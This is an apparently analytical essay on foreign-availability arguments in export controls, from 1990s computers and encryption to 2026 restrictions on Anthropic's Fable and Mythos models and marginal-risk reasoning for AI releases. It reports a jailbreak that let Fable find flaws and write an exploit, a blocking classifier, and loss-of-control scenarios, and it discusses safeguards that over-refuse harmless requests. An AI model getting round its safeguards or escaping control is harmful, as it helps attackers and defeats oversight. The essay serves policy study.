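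President Bush raised the limit to 190,000 MTOPS in January 2002. In the report to Congress, officials predicted that servers with 32 of Intel's new Itanium processors would be widely available by early that year, and they named ten companies that would make them. GAO contacted all ten and found that only Unisys was producing one as of May. Other companies planned to follow in 2003 or later, and some had no plans to, because there was little software for such powerful servers and little demand. A market research firm had no record of anyone shipping one in the first quarter.

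Unisys is American, as were four of the other companies on the list. None of the five foreign companies was making the server, so the forecast failed as a claim of foreign availability. Even if all ten companies had made the server, every machine would have depended on a processor from an American company, leaving some doubt about whether the source was really foreign.

American companies were not losing many sales either. In 2001 Commerce received 16 licence applications for computers at or above the old limit and approved all but one. Japan, the other leading exporter, sold none of these systems to China, Russia or India that year. The limit the United States had agreed with its Wassenaar Arrangement partners was still 28,000 MTOPS. Foreign competitors therefore still faced tighter limits, and GAO thought the increase gave American exporters an advantage over them.

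The Commerce Department conceded that the market might not have developed as quickly as expected, but argued that controls had to take account of how widespread computing power was becoming. Such forecasts often get the trend right but the timing wrong. The timing mattered because any benefit from the control would come before foreign companies caught up, and officials ended the control too early by treating a product due in a year or two as if it were already on sale.

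The claim of availability also drew attention away from harm. Availability can be a good reason to lift a control, but it doesn't make computers less useful to a weapons designer. Congress had also asked about military uses and national security, and officials answered those questions poorly or not at all. In August 2000 they described 22 military applications, although a study they had sponsored listed 172 that people had run on computers within the new limit. The 2002 report did not discuss what Russia or China might do with computers of up to 190,000 MTOPS, even though such computers met 98 percent of the Defense Department's military computing needs. Defense officials told GAO that they had chosen that limit based on the market and what they believed they could control. An Energy Department study in 1998 had found that fast computers would help China's nuclear program more than others,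 particularly if a treaty banned test explosions.

### Three surveys of encryption

The encryption dispute was largely about the length of keys. Each extra bit doubles the work of trying every possible key. In the mid-1990s American companies could freely export most general software with keys of up to 40 bits, which allows about a trillion possibilities. The Data Encryption Standard, or DES, used 56 bits, which allows 65,536 times as many. The government generally allowed exports of DES products only to financial institutions. Software companies complained that foreign customers could get DES or better from other suppliers.

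In late 1994 the White House ordered a study of these claims. The Commerce Department carried it out with the National Security Agency (NSA), which intercepts foreign communications. Reinsch (1996), the under secretary of commerce responsible for exports, explained the study's method to the Senate in *New Directions in Commercial Encryption Policy*. Hoffman, Balenson and colleagues (1999) updated a list that a security company had kept since 1993 in *Growing Development of Foreign Encryption Products*. Schneier, Seidel and Vijayakumar (2016) tried to repeat the 1999 survey in *A Worldwide Survey of Encryption Products*, during a later dispute over whether companies should have to build in a "backdoor" that would let the police read encrypted data.

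| Survey | Products | Main sources | Check on quality |
|---|---|---|---|
| Commerce and NSA, completed 1995 | 28 foreign programs | 31 US embassies, market researchers, a questionnaire to companies | NSA code breakers studied all 28 |
| Hoffman and colleagues, 1999 | 805 foreign products from 35 countries | Mailing lists, trade press, web searches | General comparison without test results |
| Schneier and colleagues, 2016 | 865 products from 55 countries, 546 of them foreign | Blog readers, Wikipedia lists, app stores | Marketing materials |

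The first study covered far fewer products than the others but was the only one in which experts tried to establish how strong the encryption was. Some of the 28 programs were less secure than their makers advertised, according to the Commerce press release in FAS's *PRD/NSC 48*. Customers couldn't tell, so they sometimes chose a foreign product over an American one that only looked weaker. A foreign product could therefore be comparable for one purpose and not for another. An American company loses the sale whether or not the foreign product is as strong as advertised, but the NSA loses much less if its staff can break the encryption the customer chose. Lost sales are therefore poor evidence that strong encryption is already available.

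Reinsch also reported that the availability of encryption abroad depended on the kind of software. American companies had few serious foreign rivals in general-purpose programs that included encryption, such as word processors and databases, but they faced real competition from Britain, Germany and Israel in dedicated security software. A single finding on whether encryption was available abroad would therefore have been wrong for one of the two kinds.

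Hoffman and colleagues listed many more products, 805, but only about a fifth of them (at least 167) used an algorithm they counted as stronger than DES. Their growth figures are also hard to interpret. They found 149 more products than the previous survey, in December 1997, but that survey may have missed some that were already on sale. For example, they attribute Mexico's rise from one product to six to the "discovery" of five from a company that had existed since 1996.

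Their descriptions of individual companies are more persuasive than the total. Brokat, a German company, began by selling banks stronger encryption than they could get in American web browsers, so its customers had found an alternative. Hoffman and colleagues quote a government advisory group's finding that Brokat had half of the European internet banking market by 1998. Its success also suggests that the controls helped create the foreign competition that companies then cited as a reason to lift them.

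In their 2016 survey, Schneier and colleagues found 546 foreign encryption products, down from 805 in 1999, even though encryption had become far easier to get. Very few of the 1999 products were still on the list. They suggest that the number fell because people could now download software from anywhere, so the world needed fewer versions of it. If they are right, the number of products can fall as availability rises.

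A count also gives every product the same weight. On the 2016 list, a free code library from Algeria for small hobbyist circuit boards counts the same as OpenSSL, which a large share of the world's websites have relied on. Neither group of researchers claimed to have found every product, but the omissions probably don't matter much. Since anyone can copy software, one strong and trustworthy foreign program could be enough to make strong encryption available to everyone who knows how to use it, and the other 545 would then add little.

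None of these lists can show how many people would switch. Schneier and colleagues write that switching is easy and that smart criminals would do it, though they also say that American products are the most widely used. Reinsch's evidence from the 1990s suggests that many people didn't bother. Customers chose a word processor for its word processing, and most accepted the encryption that came with it, usually the weak exportable kind. Each person who stayed with that default gave the NSA a reason to keep the control. In the notation used earlier, strong foreign encryption was available to anyone who looked, but *a*, the share of people who would actually have used it, may have been well below 1.

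### Why the president set the availability test aside

In late 1996 President Clinton moved commercial encryption from the State Department's list of military items to the Commerce Department's export controls. Ordinarily, companies could then have demanded an availability review, but Clinton (1996) declared in Executive Order 13026, *Administration of Export Controls on Encryption Products*, that the foreign availability rules did not apply to these products. Encryption's exclusion from those rules in the modern regulations goes back to this order. In a memorandum of the same day, Clinton (1996) relied on the order's terms in concluding that Commerce could take over the controls without compromising national security.

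The order gives two reasons. The first is that exports could harm national security and foreign policy "even where comparable products are or appear to be available" abroad. This is reasonable if many customers would never look for an alternative, though it contradicts the usual assumption that a control achieves nothing once they have one. The second is that the government could not discuss foreign availability in public or in court without revealing classified information. Clinton gave no example, but if the NSA knew that a popular foreign product was weak, saying so would lead its users to stop using it.

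Both reasons are plausible, and together they meant that outsiders could not test the policy. The Secretary of Commerce could still choose to consider foreign availability, but no finding could force the government to issue a licence or remove a control. The order was also much stronger than a national security override, because it had no end date.

The government relaxed the controls anyway, in a series of decisions. According to the Congressional Research Service's *Encryption Export Controls*, the Commerce Department eased them in 1996 for sales to financial institutions and for products with key recovery, which lets an authorized party retrieve the key. In 1998 the administration relaxed the rules for 56-bit products. It announced a broader change in September 1999, three months after the survey by Hoffman and colleagues, and new regulations followed on January 14, 2000.

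The Bureau of Export Administration's *2001 Foreign Policy Report* (2001) explains that, under those regulations, companies submitted a product for review before selling it and reported their exports afterwards. The government kept the power to review sales of strong encryption to foreign governments, military organizations and countries of concern. It had largely stopped trying to keep strong encryption from ordinary foreign customers, but it still learned what American companies were selling and could stop some of the most worrying sales. The Congressional Research Service's *Encryption Technology* (2001) reports that the new policy appears to have satisfied the industry, although privacy groups still worried about government surveillance.

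### Who gathered the evidence

The push for the 2002 computer decision came from the industry. In August 2001 the Computer Coalition for Responsible Exports, an alliance of American computer companies and trade associations, wrote to the Commerce Department asking it to change the limit. One of the coalition's two chairs was the director of government affairs at Unisys, the only company that turned out to be making the servers. Industry representatives told Defense officials that such servers would flood the market in early 2002, and that foreign competitors would capture it if the limit stayed the same. Commerce objected that most Wassenaar members also wanted to drop their computer controls. But the officials who prepared the president's report confirmed to GAO that the letter had prompted it.

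When GAO asked for other evidence for the forecast, Commerce could produce little that was not already in the coalition's letter. It had held meetings and looked at the manufacturers' websites. Officials said they had not done a formal availability assessment because the industry had "made its case informally", and senior officials said the department lacked the resources.

At around the same time, makers of chip-manufacturing equipment gave Commerce evidence that, in GAO's view, proved foreign competitors were selling to restricted destinations. Commerce still rejected their claim, even though it accepted a mistaken forecast from another industry. The strength of the evidence therefore seems unlikely to have decided both cases.

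The government did try to collect its own evidence on encryption, but it needed help from companies and got little. Commerce sent its questionnaire to about 200 firms, and 36 software producers answered. Reinsch called this disappointing and concluded that many companies were unwilling or unable to quantify the harm they complained of. The NSA had the skill to test foreign products, but it was hardly neutral, since its work is easier when foreigners use weak encryption. On the other side, the advocacy group Americans for Computer Privacy paid for part of the 1999 survey, and two of the survey's five authors worked for Network Associates, a security software company.

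Evidence from an interested party can still be useful if other people can check it. Hoffman and colleagues listed the products and their makers, so a sceptical official could have ordered one and tested it. The NSA's tests were probably better evidence of quality, but the public saw only a declassified version of the study reporting them.

The server forecast was easy to check too. GAO's staff looked at the ten companies' websites, contacted the companies and asked a market research firm for shipment figures. The whole review, including interviews with three government departments, took about six months, and the new limit was already in force when GAO published it.

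## Availability claims when AI models were put under export control

Officials who raised the computer limits had to predict what foreign companies would soon be selling, and were sometimes wrong. When the Biden administration wrote export controls for AI models in January 2025, it avoided forecasts by tying the controls to the most powerful model already published.

### A limit tied to the best open-weight model

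The administration's AI diffusion rule restricted advanced chips and the weights of some closed models. According to WilmerHale's *BIS Issues Long-Awaited Export Controls on AI* (2025), the rule covered only models trained with at least 10^26 computational operations. Exporters would need a licence to send these models' weights anywhere in the world, and officials would normally refuse one for destinations outside a group of close allies. The rule exempted all open-weight models and any closed model less powerful than the most powerful open-weight one.

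The Bureau of Industry and Security compared models by their training operations, which it considered "a reasonable proxy" for performance, as Gibson Dunn's *BIS Lays the Groundwork for Global and Metered Access to Frontier AI* (2025) reports. If the most powerful open-weight model took *C* operations to train, a closed model needed a licence only if its own training took at least

max(10^26, *C*) operations.

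Suppose a Chinese company publishes a model trained with 3 × 10^26 operations. The rule would stop covering a closed American model trained with 2 × 10^26 operations that same day, but would still cover one trained with 4 × 10^26. The American developer wouldn't have to file a claim or wait months while the Commerce and Defense Departments argued over evidence from product brochures.

The formula was quick to apply because it left out most of what the older availability test examines. The number of training operations is at best a rough guide to how well a model can help with hacking or virology, and a developer with better methods gets more out of the same amount of computing. A wastefully trained open-weight model could therefore have exempted a much more dangerous closed model from control, while an efficiently trained one could have matched a closed model's abilities without exempting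 it. The open-weight model didn't have to be foreign or independent, so an American company could have exempted its own smaller closed models by publishing one large model.

Companies could also retrain an open-weight model privately and export the result without a licence, as long as the extra training stayed within 10^25 operations or 10% of the total, whichever was higher. Officials were in effect assuming that a little more training adds little to what is already available. That assumption is doubtful if all the extra training is on a dangerous subject.

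*The Open-Weight Paradox* criticizes the exemption for open-weight models for leaving most open-source development outside the controls. Oddly, a company needed permission to send its weights to one customer in Brazil, but apparently not to publish them for everyone. In *How Export Controls Can—and Cannot—Reduce the Risks of Open-Weight Models*, Khawam (2026) stresses the loss of control over published weights. This is a good reason not to require a license for copies of a model that is already public, but it doesn't justify exempting a model that nobody has published yet.

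The formula never released any model from the controls. In January 2025 the Bureau believed that no existing model met the threshold, and on May 13, two days before the main licence requirements were due to start, the Trump administration announced that it was withdrawing the rule. According to Nextgov's *Commerce rescinds Biden-era AI export controls* (2025), the Bureau said the rule would have stifled American innovation, burdened companies and damaged diplomatic relations. None of these reasons concerned availability. The Bureau promised a replacement, but Baker McKenzie's *BIS Begins Rescinding AI Diffusion Rule and Issues Guidance on Huawei ICs* notes that it gave no timeline.

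Thirteen months later, Commerce officials wanted to restrict a particular American model. Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* explains that they probably could not use the control list, because the rule that would have created its category for model weights had been withdrawn. They instead sent a confidential letter to one company. The letter had no published threshold and made no provision for what other developers had already released.

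### Eighteen days in June 2026

On June 9, 2026, Anthropic released two versions of the same model. Claude Fable 5 was for the general public and had strong safeguards against its use in hacking. Claude Mythos 5 had fewer safeguards, and Anthropic offered it only to trusted partners in Project Glasswing, a program for defending computer systems.

Researchers at Amazon then reported a weakness in Fable's safeguards. According to Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026), once the researchers got past the safeguards, Fable identified a number of software vulnerabilities and in one case wrote code showing how to exploit the flaw. The government learned of the report, and according to Axios' *Commerce Department greenlights limited return of Anthropic's Mythos* (2026), the administration complained that Anthropic had not responded seriously to Amazon's concerns.

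At 5:21 p.m. on Friday, June 12, Anthropic received a letter from Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick requiring a licence before any foreign national could access Claude Fable 5 or Claude Mythos 5. The requirement applied both abroad and in the United States, and it covered Anthropic's own foreign employees. The company had roughly 90 minutes to comply, according to Spencer Fane's *Ceasefire, Not Peace Treaty* (2026). It could not reliably check users' nationality in real time, so it switched both models off worldwide. Greenberg Traurig's *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5* describes the order as the first known American use of export controls against a particular frontier model.

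Lutnick first relaxed the controls two weeks later, on June 26, when he let a list of approved organizations use Mythos again, along with their foreign employees and Anthropic's. Fable remained unavailable. Mythos had fewer safeguards than Fable, but officials knew who would be using it, whereas anyone could sign up for Fable. On June 30 Lutnick withdrew the controls on both models, and Fable returned to the public the next day.

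### What the government gave as its reason

In his letter of June 12, Lutnick warned that military intelligence users in China, Russia or other countries of concern might use the models, according to a Reuters story in the Miami Herald, *US saw risk of Anthropic models being diverted to foreign military intelligence*. He relied partly on a regulation about exports to such users and partly on a law allowing interim controls on emerging technology. But the letter applied to every foreign national, including a Canadian programmer with no connection to any government, and he did not explain in it what a military intelligence agency would use the models for.

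It also gave Anthropic no details of the security concern. On June 18 four members of Congress asked Lutnick for the technical evaluations behind the decision (Office of Rep. Liccardo, *Recent Application of Export Administration Regulations*, 2026). They asked whether the worrying capability was unique to one model or also present in others that remained in public use, including open-weight ones, and whether Commerce had tested all models against the same standard. An availability assessment would have to answer these questions. The public record of the episode contains neither such a comparison from Commerce nor the Amazon report.

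Outsiders can't settle the basic facts. Mayer Brown describes press accounts that the bypass gave access to Fable's unrestricted hacking abilities, such as finding previously unknown flaws. Anthropic maintained that the model had found only a few minor flaws that were already known. The law professor Alan Rozenshtein called the order "a standardless export letter based on contested technical facts".

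### Anthropic's evidence

On the first evening, Anthropic said in its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* that it had reviewed the report it believed the order was based on. It said that other models, including OpenAI's GPT-5.5, had the same level of capability and could find the flaws without anyone bypassing their safeguards. On June 30, it named the models it had tried.

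| Model | Developer | Found the reported flaws | Reproduced the exploit demonstration |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.8 | Anthropic | Yes | Yes |
| GPT-5.5 | OpenAI | Yes | Yes |
| Kimi K2.7 | Moonshot AI | Yes | Yes |
| GPT-5.4 | OpenAI | Not stated | Yes |
| Claude Opus 4.7, Opus 4.6, Sonnet 4.6 and Haiku 4.5 | Anthropic | Not stated | Yes |

This is better evidence than a general benchmark score, because Anthropic tested other models on the tasks that had caused the alarm. If Anthropic's account is right, someone who used this bypass gained almost nothing beyond what an ordinary user of GPT-5.5 already had.

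The test is much weaker evidence about Fable as a whole. Every model Anthropic tested could reproduce the exploit, so the task was too easy to show how far apart the models were. Anthropic itself believes the gap is large. The same announcement describes Mythos 5, which is Fable without the added safeguards, as better than any other model at finding and exploiting vulnerabilities, and better than all but the most skilled human experts.

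Which comparison matters depends on what worried officials. If they were worried about the flaws Amazon reported, other models were comparable and the control was pointless. If they saw the report as a sign that someone might soon gain access to all of Mythos's capabilities, the right comparison was between Mythos and the best alternative, and Anthropic's own description of Mythos implies that it had no equal. Anthropic responded to the second worry by saying that its safeguards were holding. No tester had found a universal jailbreak, a technique that unlocks a wide range of blocked abilities at once, though Anthropic conceded that someone would probably find one eventually. The replication tests provide no evidence about whether the safeguards would hold.

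The other criteria from export law give mixed results. GPT-5.5 and the older Claude models are closed, but if they did these tasks for anyone who asked, their safeguards weren't keeping this help from anyone with an account. However, seven of the eight named models are American, five of them Anthropic's own, so the claim of a non-US source depends entirely on Kimi K2.7, from a company in Beijing.

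One foreign source can be enough, as it was for the Chinese etching machines. But there is some doubt about whether Kimi was developed independently of American models. SiliconANGLE reports that a White House official later accused Moonshot of training a newer model, Kimi K3, on the answers of American models, though there was no evidence that it had used Mythos. Even if K2.7 was trained in a similar way, it was already available.

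Anthropic gave no evidence about quantity, but it hardly needed to for this threat. Chinese and Russian intelligence agencies presumably have the computers and staff to run a model like Kimi, so *a*, the share who could have got this routine help elsewhere, was probably close to 1. These agencies are also among those best able to exploit Mythos's full abilities if the safeguards failed.

Anthropic had an obvious stake in the result, since its two newest models were off the market while it ran the tests. Naming the other models makes the claim more credible, because OpenAI or Moonshot could object if the claim about its model were false. But Anthropic didn't identify the flaws in its announcement or give the number of attempts each model needed. A model that finds a flaw on its first try is more useful to an attacker than one that finds it on its fiftieth, and "could identify" describes both.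 It also matters whether the testers told the other models where to look. Anthropic reviewed the Amazon report with the government and Amazon, so people outside the company saw the evidence, but neither the government nor Amazon has publicly confirmed the replications.

### Safeguards or availability

Anthropic argued that the bypass was harmless, but also blocked it. It trained a new classifier, a smaller AI system that monitors conversations and stops suspicious requests. Anthropic reported that the classifier blocked the technique in over 99% of cases. It also led to more refusals of harmless requests during ordinary programming. Researchers at the Commerce Department's Center for AI Standards and Innovation tested the old and new safeguards and, according to Anthropic, agreed that both were extraordinarily strong. The company also promised the government earlier access to future models,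 quick warnings about serious bypasses, and staff and computing power for joint research.

When the new classifier blocks a request to Fable, the system passes it to Opus 4.8, one of the models that Anthropic had found could identify the same flaws. So if the replication tests were accurate and the capability was already available, the classifier took very little away from an attacker. It may still have been worth building, because it showed officials that Anthropic could repair a weakness within weeks.

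Lutnick's public explanations were about safeguards and cooperation. In the June 26 letter, which Axios saw, he wrote that talks had "yielded significant progress" and that Anthropic had committed to work with the government on standards and releases. He added that Commerce had evaluated the risk of diversion and that he was satisfied that appropriate safeguards were in place. Four days later, in a statement quoted in Fox Business' *Trump administration lifts Claude Mythos 5, Fable 5 export restrictions*, he based the full withdrawal on the risks "now presented" by the models. The word "now" suggests that he thought the risk had fallen since June 12, rather than that other models had made the control pointless from the start.

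The Next Web's *US lifts export controls on Anthropic’s Fable 5, clearing the model’s return* likewise attributes the decision to Anthropic's security commitments. None of these explanations credits the availability claim or mentions GPT-5.5, Kimi or any other alternative. The replication tests may still have persuaded officials in private that the bypass was minor.

Commerce also had legal reasons to settle. It had treated sending a prompt to a model and getting an answer as an export, although it had concluded in published opinions from 2009, 2011 and 2014 that using software remotely is not an export. On June 23 an Anthropic customer with employees in Canada sued to overturn the order, arguing in part that Commerce had exceeded its powers. Nothing shows that the lawsuit influenced Lutnick, but it is another reason not to treat the outcome as a judgment on the evidence.

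Anthropic's claim was at least partly right but had no visible effect. The computer industry's claim succeeded in 2002, although its forecast was wrong. Commerce decided both cases without publishing a formal availability assessment.

### Capability gain

Anthropic blamed part of the trouble on the lack of an agreed way to judge how serious a bypass is. With Amazon, Microsoft, Google and other partners, it proposed scoring each bypass on four criteria. The first is *capability gain*: "How far beyond existing tools does the jailbreak take the user?" The score is low if people can reach the same capability with widely available tools, including weaker AI models, and high if the bypass would greatly speed up even experts. The other three are how many kinds of attack the bypass helps with, how much effort it takes to turn it into an attack, and how easy it is to discover.

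Capability gain is uplift measured from a baseline that already includes AI. Based on Anthropic's tests, the bypass in the Amazon report would score close to zero. A universal jailbreak of Fable would score very high, because it would give users capabilities that only Mythos has. Capability gain is therefore a sensible way to separate the two worries that the June dispute conflated. It would also have given Commerce a reason to ask for a comparison with other models before sending its letter.

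Anthropic's outline has some of the weaknesses of earlier availability tests. It doesn't define "widely available", a term that caused GAO much trouble with the computer limits. It doesn't require the existing tools to come from someone else, so a developer could lower a bypass's score by pointing to its own older models. The score would also fall whenever any company released a capable model, even if an attacker could still do as much damage with the bypass as before. The definition of a high score refers to experts, so it is unclear how to score a bypass that helps them little but helps beginners a great deal.

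The framework also needs someone to score each bypass. Anthropic presents it as a way to calibrate its own response to new bypasses, and it would be the first to know about many of them. It called the proposal a work in progress and did not explain how to combine the four scores. A bypass that scores low on capability gain but high on discoverability might not matter much, or it might need fixing that day because many people are about to try it.

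### Whether rivals gained

Some critics argue that the shutdown itself made alternatives more available. R Street Institute's *Model Panic* contends that the shutdown helped Chinese developers of open-weight models, which were close in capability and much cheaper, and showed foreign customers that Washington could switch off an American model overnight. An essay in Lawfare makes the related argument that three years of tightening chip controls did not produce a lasting Chinese lag, and that Chinese open-weight models gained ground on OpenRouter, a service that directs users' requests to many different models.

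The argument is plausible and has a precedent in Brokat, the German company that sold banks the encryption American firms could not export. A business that built its products on Fable had good reason to find a replacement that no American official could withdraw. But the Chinese models' growing share on OpenRouter doesn't show that the shutdown caused the growth, since those models were also cheap and improving. Customers who lost Fable could also switch to American models, because Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5 stayed on sale throughout. Measuring the effect would require knowing how many customers left during those 18 days, where they went, and how many came back in July.

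The White House finished a voluntary review process for new models that August but did not plan to publish it. Tech Brew's *The White House sets open weights free* reports that, according to a leaked detail, the process doesn't cover open-weight models. If that is right, the government will again examine closed models but not open-weight ones, which it can't recall.

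## How much credit availability deserves

If Anthropic's tests in June 2026 were right, GPT-5.5 or Kimi K2.7 would have given an attacker the same help as the bypassed Fable. Most people would agree that this should count in Fable's favor, but they disagree about whether it should cancel the risk entirely or only reduce it. The answer depends on who would use the models and how many other developers are making the same argument.

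### The case for full credit

A safeguard against misuse is worth having if it prevents harm. If an attacker who meets a refusal simply opens another model and gets the same answer, the refusal has prevented nothing, and it still gets in the way of everyone else. Kapoor and colleagues turned this reasoning into a procedure for assessing open-weight models, based on the way computer security specialists analyze threats. It has six steps:

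1. Identify the threat, including who the attackers are and what resources they have.
2. Describe the risk that exists without open-weight models.
3. Describe the existing defenses, such as spam filters and criminal laws.
4. Look for evidence that open-weight models add to the risk, given those defenses.
5. Consider how easily people could build new defenses.
6. State the uncertainties and assumptions.

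Kapoor and colleagues tried the procedure on two threats and got opposite results. The first was software that searches automatically for security flaws. Attackers had used such tools for years, but so had defenders, who could find the flaws first and fix them. The researchers knew of no evidence that malicious users had automated the search with open-weight models, and judged the marginal risk to be low.

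The second threat, fake sexual images of real people, was not new either. People had long made them with Photoshop, and users of one Telegram bot had generated over 100,000 such images of women with older techniques. Kapoor and colleagues still found considerable marginal risk, because someone could retrain an open-weight image model to depict a particular person, and people with no skill could then use the result. Those people already had access to Photoshop, but they couldn't make images of comparable quality with it.

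By the same analysis, availability deserves nearly full credit in the case of the next image model. Many existing models run on a phone or laptop, so Kapoor and colleagues think that stopping their spread is generally infeasible. Withholding one more equivalent model would protect almost nobody. They recommend cracking down on models tailored for making these images, and on the distribution of the images.

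The low rating for security flaws is less credible now. It assumed that defenders would keep better access to the best tools and that the balance between attack and defense would not change dramatically as models improved. Closed models such as Mythos 5 have since become far better at hacking, and an open-weight model with the same ability would need a new assessment. The sixth step makes it easy to see which assumptions to recheck.

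Safeguards that don't prevent misuse still get in the way of legitimate users. A post on the blog AI Snake Oil discusses scam emails that trick people into opening a malicious link. The text of such an email can look innocent because the danger is in the link, which the model never sees. A model that refused to write persuasive, personalized emails would constantly refuse marketers. One reader objected that a company running a closed model has a better chance of noticing a scammer, because it has the user's account details and sees every request they make. That is a good reason to monitor accounts, but it doesn't justify refusing to write persuasive emails for everyone.

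Restrictions also hinder some defensive work. People repairing their own software ask many of the same questions as attackers, so Anthropic's new classifier for Fable blocked more harmless programming requests. Tse and colleagues point out that defenders can adapt open-weight models and run them on their own computers, which makes them less dependent on a few companies. If attackers already have an equivalent model, restricting another mostly affects people who follow the rules.

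People who argue that releasing a model adds no danger because attackers can already use an equally good one rarely mention that defenders can usually use it too. Defenders therefore don't lose much when a developer withholds another model, though they lose more if they have a reason to avoid the alternative, such as a company policy against Chinese models. A developer who makes this argument should be modest about the benefits its own model adds.

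Kapoor and colleagues don't present their procedure as a complete rule for releasing models. It doesn't weigh the added risk against the added benefits, and it covers only threats people have already thought of. "Marginal" risk means added risk, which may be large. They explained this to a reader of their blog who thought they were calling the risks low.

### When a second source adds nothing

If one developer's model will help a terrorist with a biological weapon, a second developer might consider relaxing its own safeguards to match. Williams and colleagues set out three conditions under which doing so would leave the risk of misuse unchanged, assuming the two models are equally capable. The terrorist has to know that the first model can help, be able to switch to it easily, and gain nothing from using both. Williams and colleagues consider the first two conditions questionable and the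 third unlikely to hold.

An attacker may use the best-known chatbot even if a more obscure one is more capable and refuses less. Relaxing the safeguards on the best-known one would then help that attacker a great deal. AI developers can easily overlook this because they follow each other's releases closely and assume that everyone else does too. A developer who names the dangerous alternative in a public risk assessment also makes attackers more likely to learn about it.

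Switching usually takes little money or effort, but moving from a chat window to a downloaded model can mean renting computers and getting unfamiliar software to work. The move tends to get easier after a model is released. Tse and colleagues describe how a skilled team can remove a model's safeguards and publish the altered version, which ordinary users can then download without modifying anything.

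The earlier novice example shows how much these conditions matter. Novices succeed 5% of the time with only the internet, 9% with the existing open-weight model and 10% with the new one. If half of them would otherwise have used the existing model and the other half only the internet, the new model adds 3 points.

Of those 3 points, 2.5 come from the fifty novices in a hundred whom the existing model never reached, and only half a point comes from the fifty who already had it. The uplift therefore depends on how many people the new model reaches as well as on its ability. If it reached only half of the people who had missed the existing model, it would add 1.75 points. A company with hundreds of millions of users should therefore get less credit for availability than a little-known company with an identical model.

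The third condition is the hardest to check, because two models may be good at different things, such as planning an attack and writing the code for it. Suppose that novices who have both models succeed 13% of the time. The fifty who already had the existing model now produce 6.5 successes and the others produce 5, for a total of 11.5, compared with 7 if the new model had not come out. The new model adds 4.5 points, though it beats the old one by only one point. An evaluator who tested the two models separately would not find the 13% success rate.

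### Accidents and loss of control

The argument from availability works best for deliberate misuse, because someone who wants to do harm can look for the model with the weakest safeguards. People who are harmed by accident don't look for such a model. A teenager who asks a chatbot about suicide will probably use whichever one is already on their phone. If its developer has relaxed the safeguards because a rival did, that teenager is worse off, even though a model with equally weak safeguards was already available.

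Williams and colleagues expect accidents such as bad health advice to increase with the number of people exposed. Suppose a rival's carelessly designed model seriously harms one user in 100,000. A company with 50 million users that copies the design would harm 500 of them, however many people the rival has already harmed. The company could claim credit only for users who would otherwise have used the rival's model.

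Loss of control means that an AI system acts against its developer's intentions and nobody can stop it. This risk also grows with the number of systems. In an example from Williams and colleagues, one model has a 1% chance of causing such an event, and a second could double that chance. If the chances are independent, the exact figure is 1.99% for two models and 9.6% for ten. Escaped models might also exchange code or strategies, which would make them harder to control than any one alone.

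A second AI developer adds less to the total risk if its risk is correlated with the first's, or if one disaster would kill everyone. *marginal risk is bs*, a post on the forum LessWrong, argues against judging developers by the risk they add. Its main comparison is with a laboratory so careless that it has a 1% chance each month of starting a pandemic. Finding an equally careless laboratory elsewhere would not excuse the first. But the post concedes in a footnote that AI developers use similar technology, so their systems may well be safe or unsafe together. It also concedes that if two AI systems would each have killed everyone, the second makes no difference.

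A commenter on the post worked through an extreme case. Each of three developers has an 80% chance of building an AI system that could kill everyone, and a 90% chance of failing to make it safe. The first system to arrive decides what happens. The chance of disaster is about 89.3% with three developers and 86.4% with two, so the third adds less than 3 percentage points.

Any of the three can be counted as the third. If each one's contribution is measured with the other two already in place, each comes to 2.88 points. Each measurement is correct, yet the three add up to only 8.64 points, less than a tenth of the actual danger. The commenter acknowledged that this kind of calculation ignores the possibility of developers coordinating.

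*Risk thresholds for frontier AI* distinguishes between dangers that AI makes worse, such as cyberattacks, and dangers that AI creates, such as systems escaping human control. It recommends using marginal risk mainly for the first kind. For the second, there was no pre-AI risk to subtract, and if every company subtracts the risk from other companies' systems, almost all of the danger can go uncounted.

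### Small steps and moving baselines

The risk of deliberate misuse can also grow through many releases that each add a little. Suppose a policy allows any release that raises novices' success rate by less than 2 percentage points over the best model already available. If ten models come out in turn and each adds 1.5 points, the policy allows all of them, and the success rate rises by 15 points in total.

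| Release | Novices' success rate | Added to the best existing model | Added to internet only |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 5% | | |
| First | 6.5% | 1.5 points | 1.5 points |
| Second | 8% | 1.5 points | 3 points |
| Tenth | 20% | 1.5 points | 15 points |

All ten releases comply with the policy, and together they quadruple the success rate. Measured against a pre-AI baseline, the second release would have exceeded the limit.

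In *Distinguishing Pre-AI and Post-AI Baselines in Marginal Risk Reporting*, Alaga and Chen warn that every model can look safe as an increment while the cumulative risk becomes unacceptable. The Frontier Model Forum calls this "risk creep", and Williams and colleagues compare it to a frog that doesn't notice the water heating up. *Intolerable Risk Threshold Recommendations for Artificial Intelligence* goes further and warns of exponential growth in risk, which would happen if a policy set its limit as a ratio. For example, ten increases of 20% each would raise a 5% success rate to about 31%.

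A developer can also exploit the limit on purpose. As *marginal risk is bs* points out, moving at the same pace in smaller steps reduces the marginal risk of each step. If a model that adds 3 points would fail, the developer could release a halfway version first so that each release stays within the limit. Export officials have a rule against instalments to prevent much the same tactic.

Giving credit for availability leads to creep only when there is an allowance above zero and the baseline rises with each increase. A model that adds exactly nothing still adds nothing when ten companies release it, provided that the three conditions for misuse hold. But in practice there is usually an allowance, even if the policy doesn't mention one, because small trials can't detect small differences. A policy of releasing models that show "no detectable uplift" over existing ones could therefore let through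 all ten models in the table.

A fixed baseline would stop the creep, but the Frontier Model Forum argues that it could hold back a careful developer while less careful ones carry on, and that developers could not sustain it without common standards. A fixed baseline would also miss changes unrelated to AI. If cheaper laboratory equipment raised the internet-only success rate from 5% to 7%, a developer still using the old figure would wrongly attribute those 2 percentage points to its model.

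The fixed baseline can also overstate what a single decision would achieve. When the tenth developer in the table decides whether to release its model, novices already succeed 18.5% of the time. Withholding that model would prevent only 1.5 points of the 15-point increase, so the developer can reasonably object to a risk assessment that counts all 15 as preventable by its decision.

The disagreement is therefore partly about who is deciding, because a single developer controls 1.5 points, while a regulator who can set a rule for all ten developers controls 15. The post-AI figure is the right one for estimating the effect of one release, and the pre-AI figure is better for deciding whether the industry as a whole has gone too far. If a developer reports only the post-AI figure, nobody has the information needed to judge the industry as a whole.

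Transport regulators use a principle that resembles a post-AI baseline but is much safer. Williams and colleagues describe a European rule that a new system must be at least as safe overall as existing ones, which leaves no room for small increases in danger. A new railway signalling system also usually replaces an old one, whereas a new AI model joins those already in use. Williams and colleagues doubt that any regulator would grant an airline weaker safety rules because a competitor had killed more passengers.

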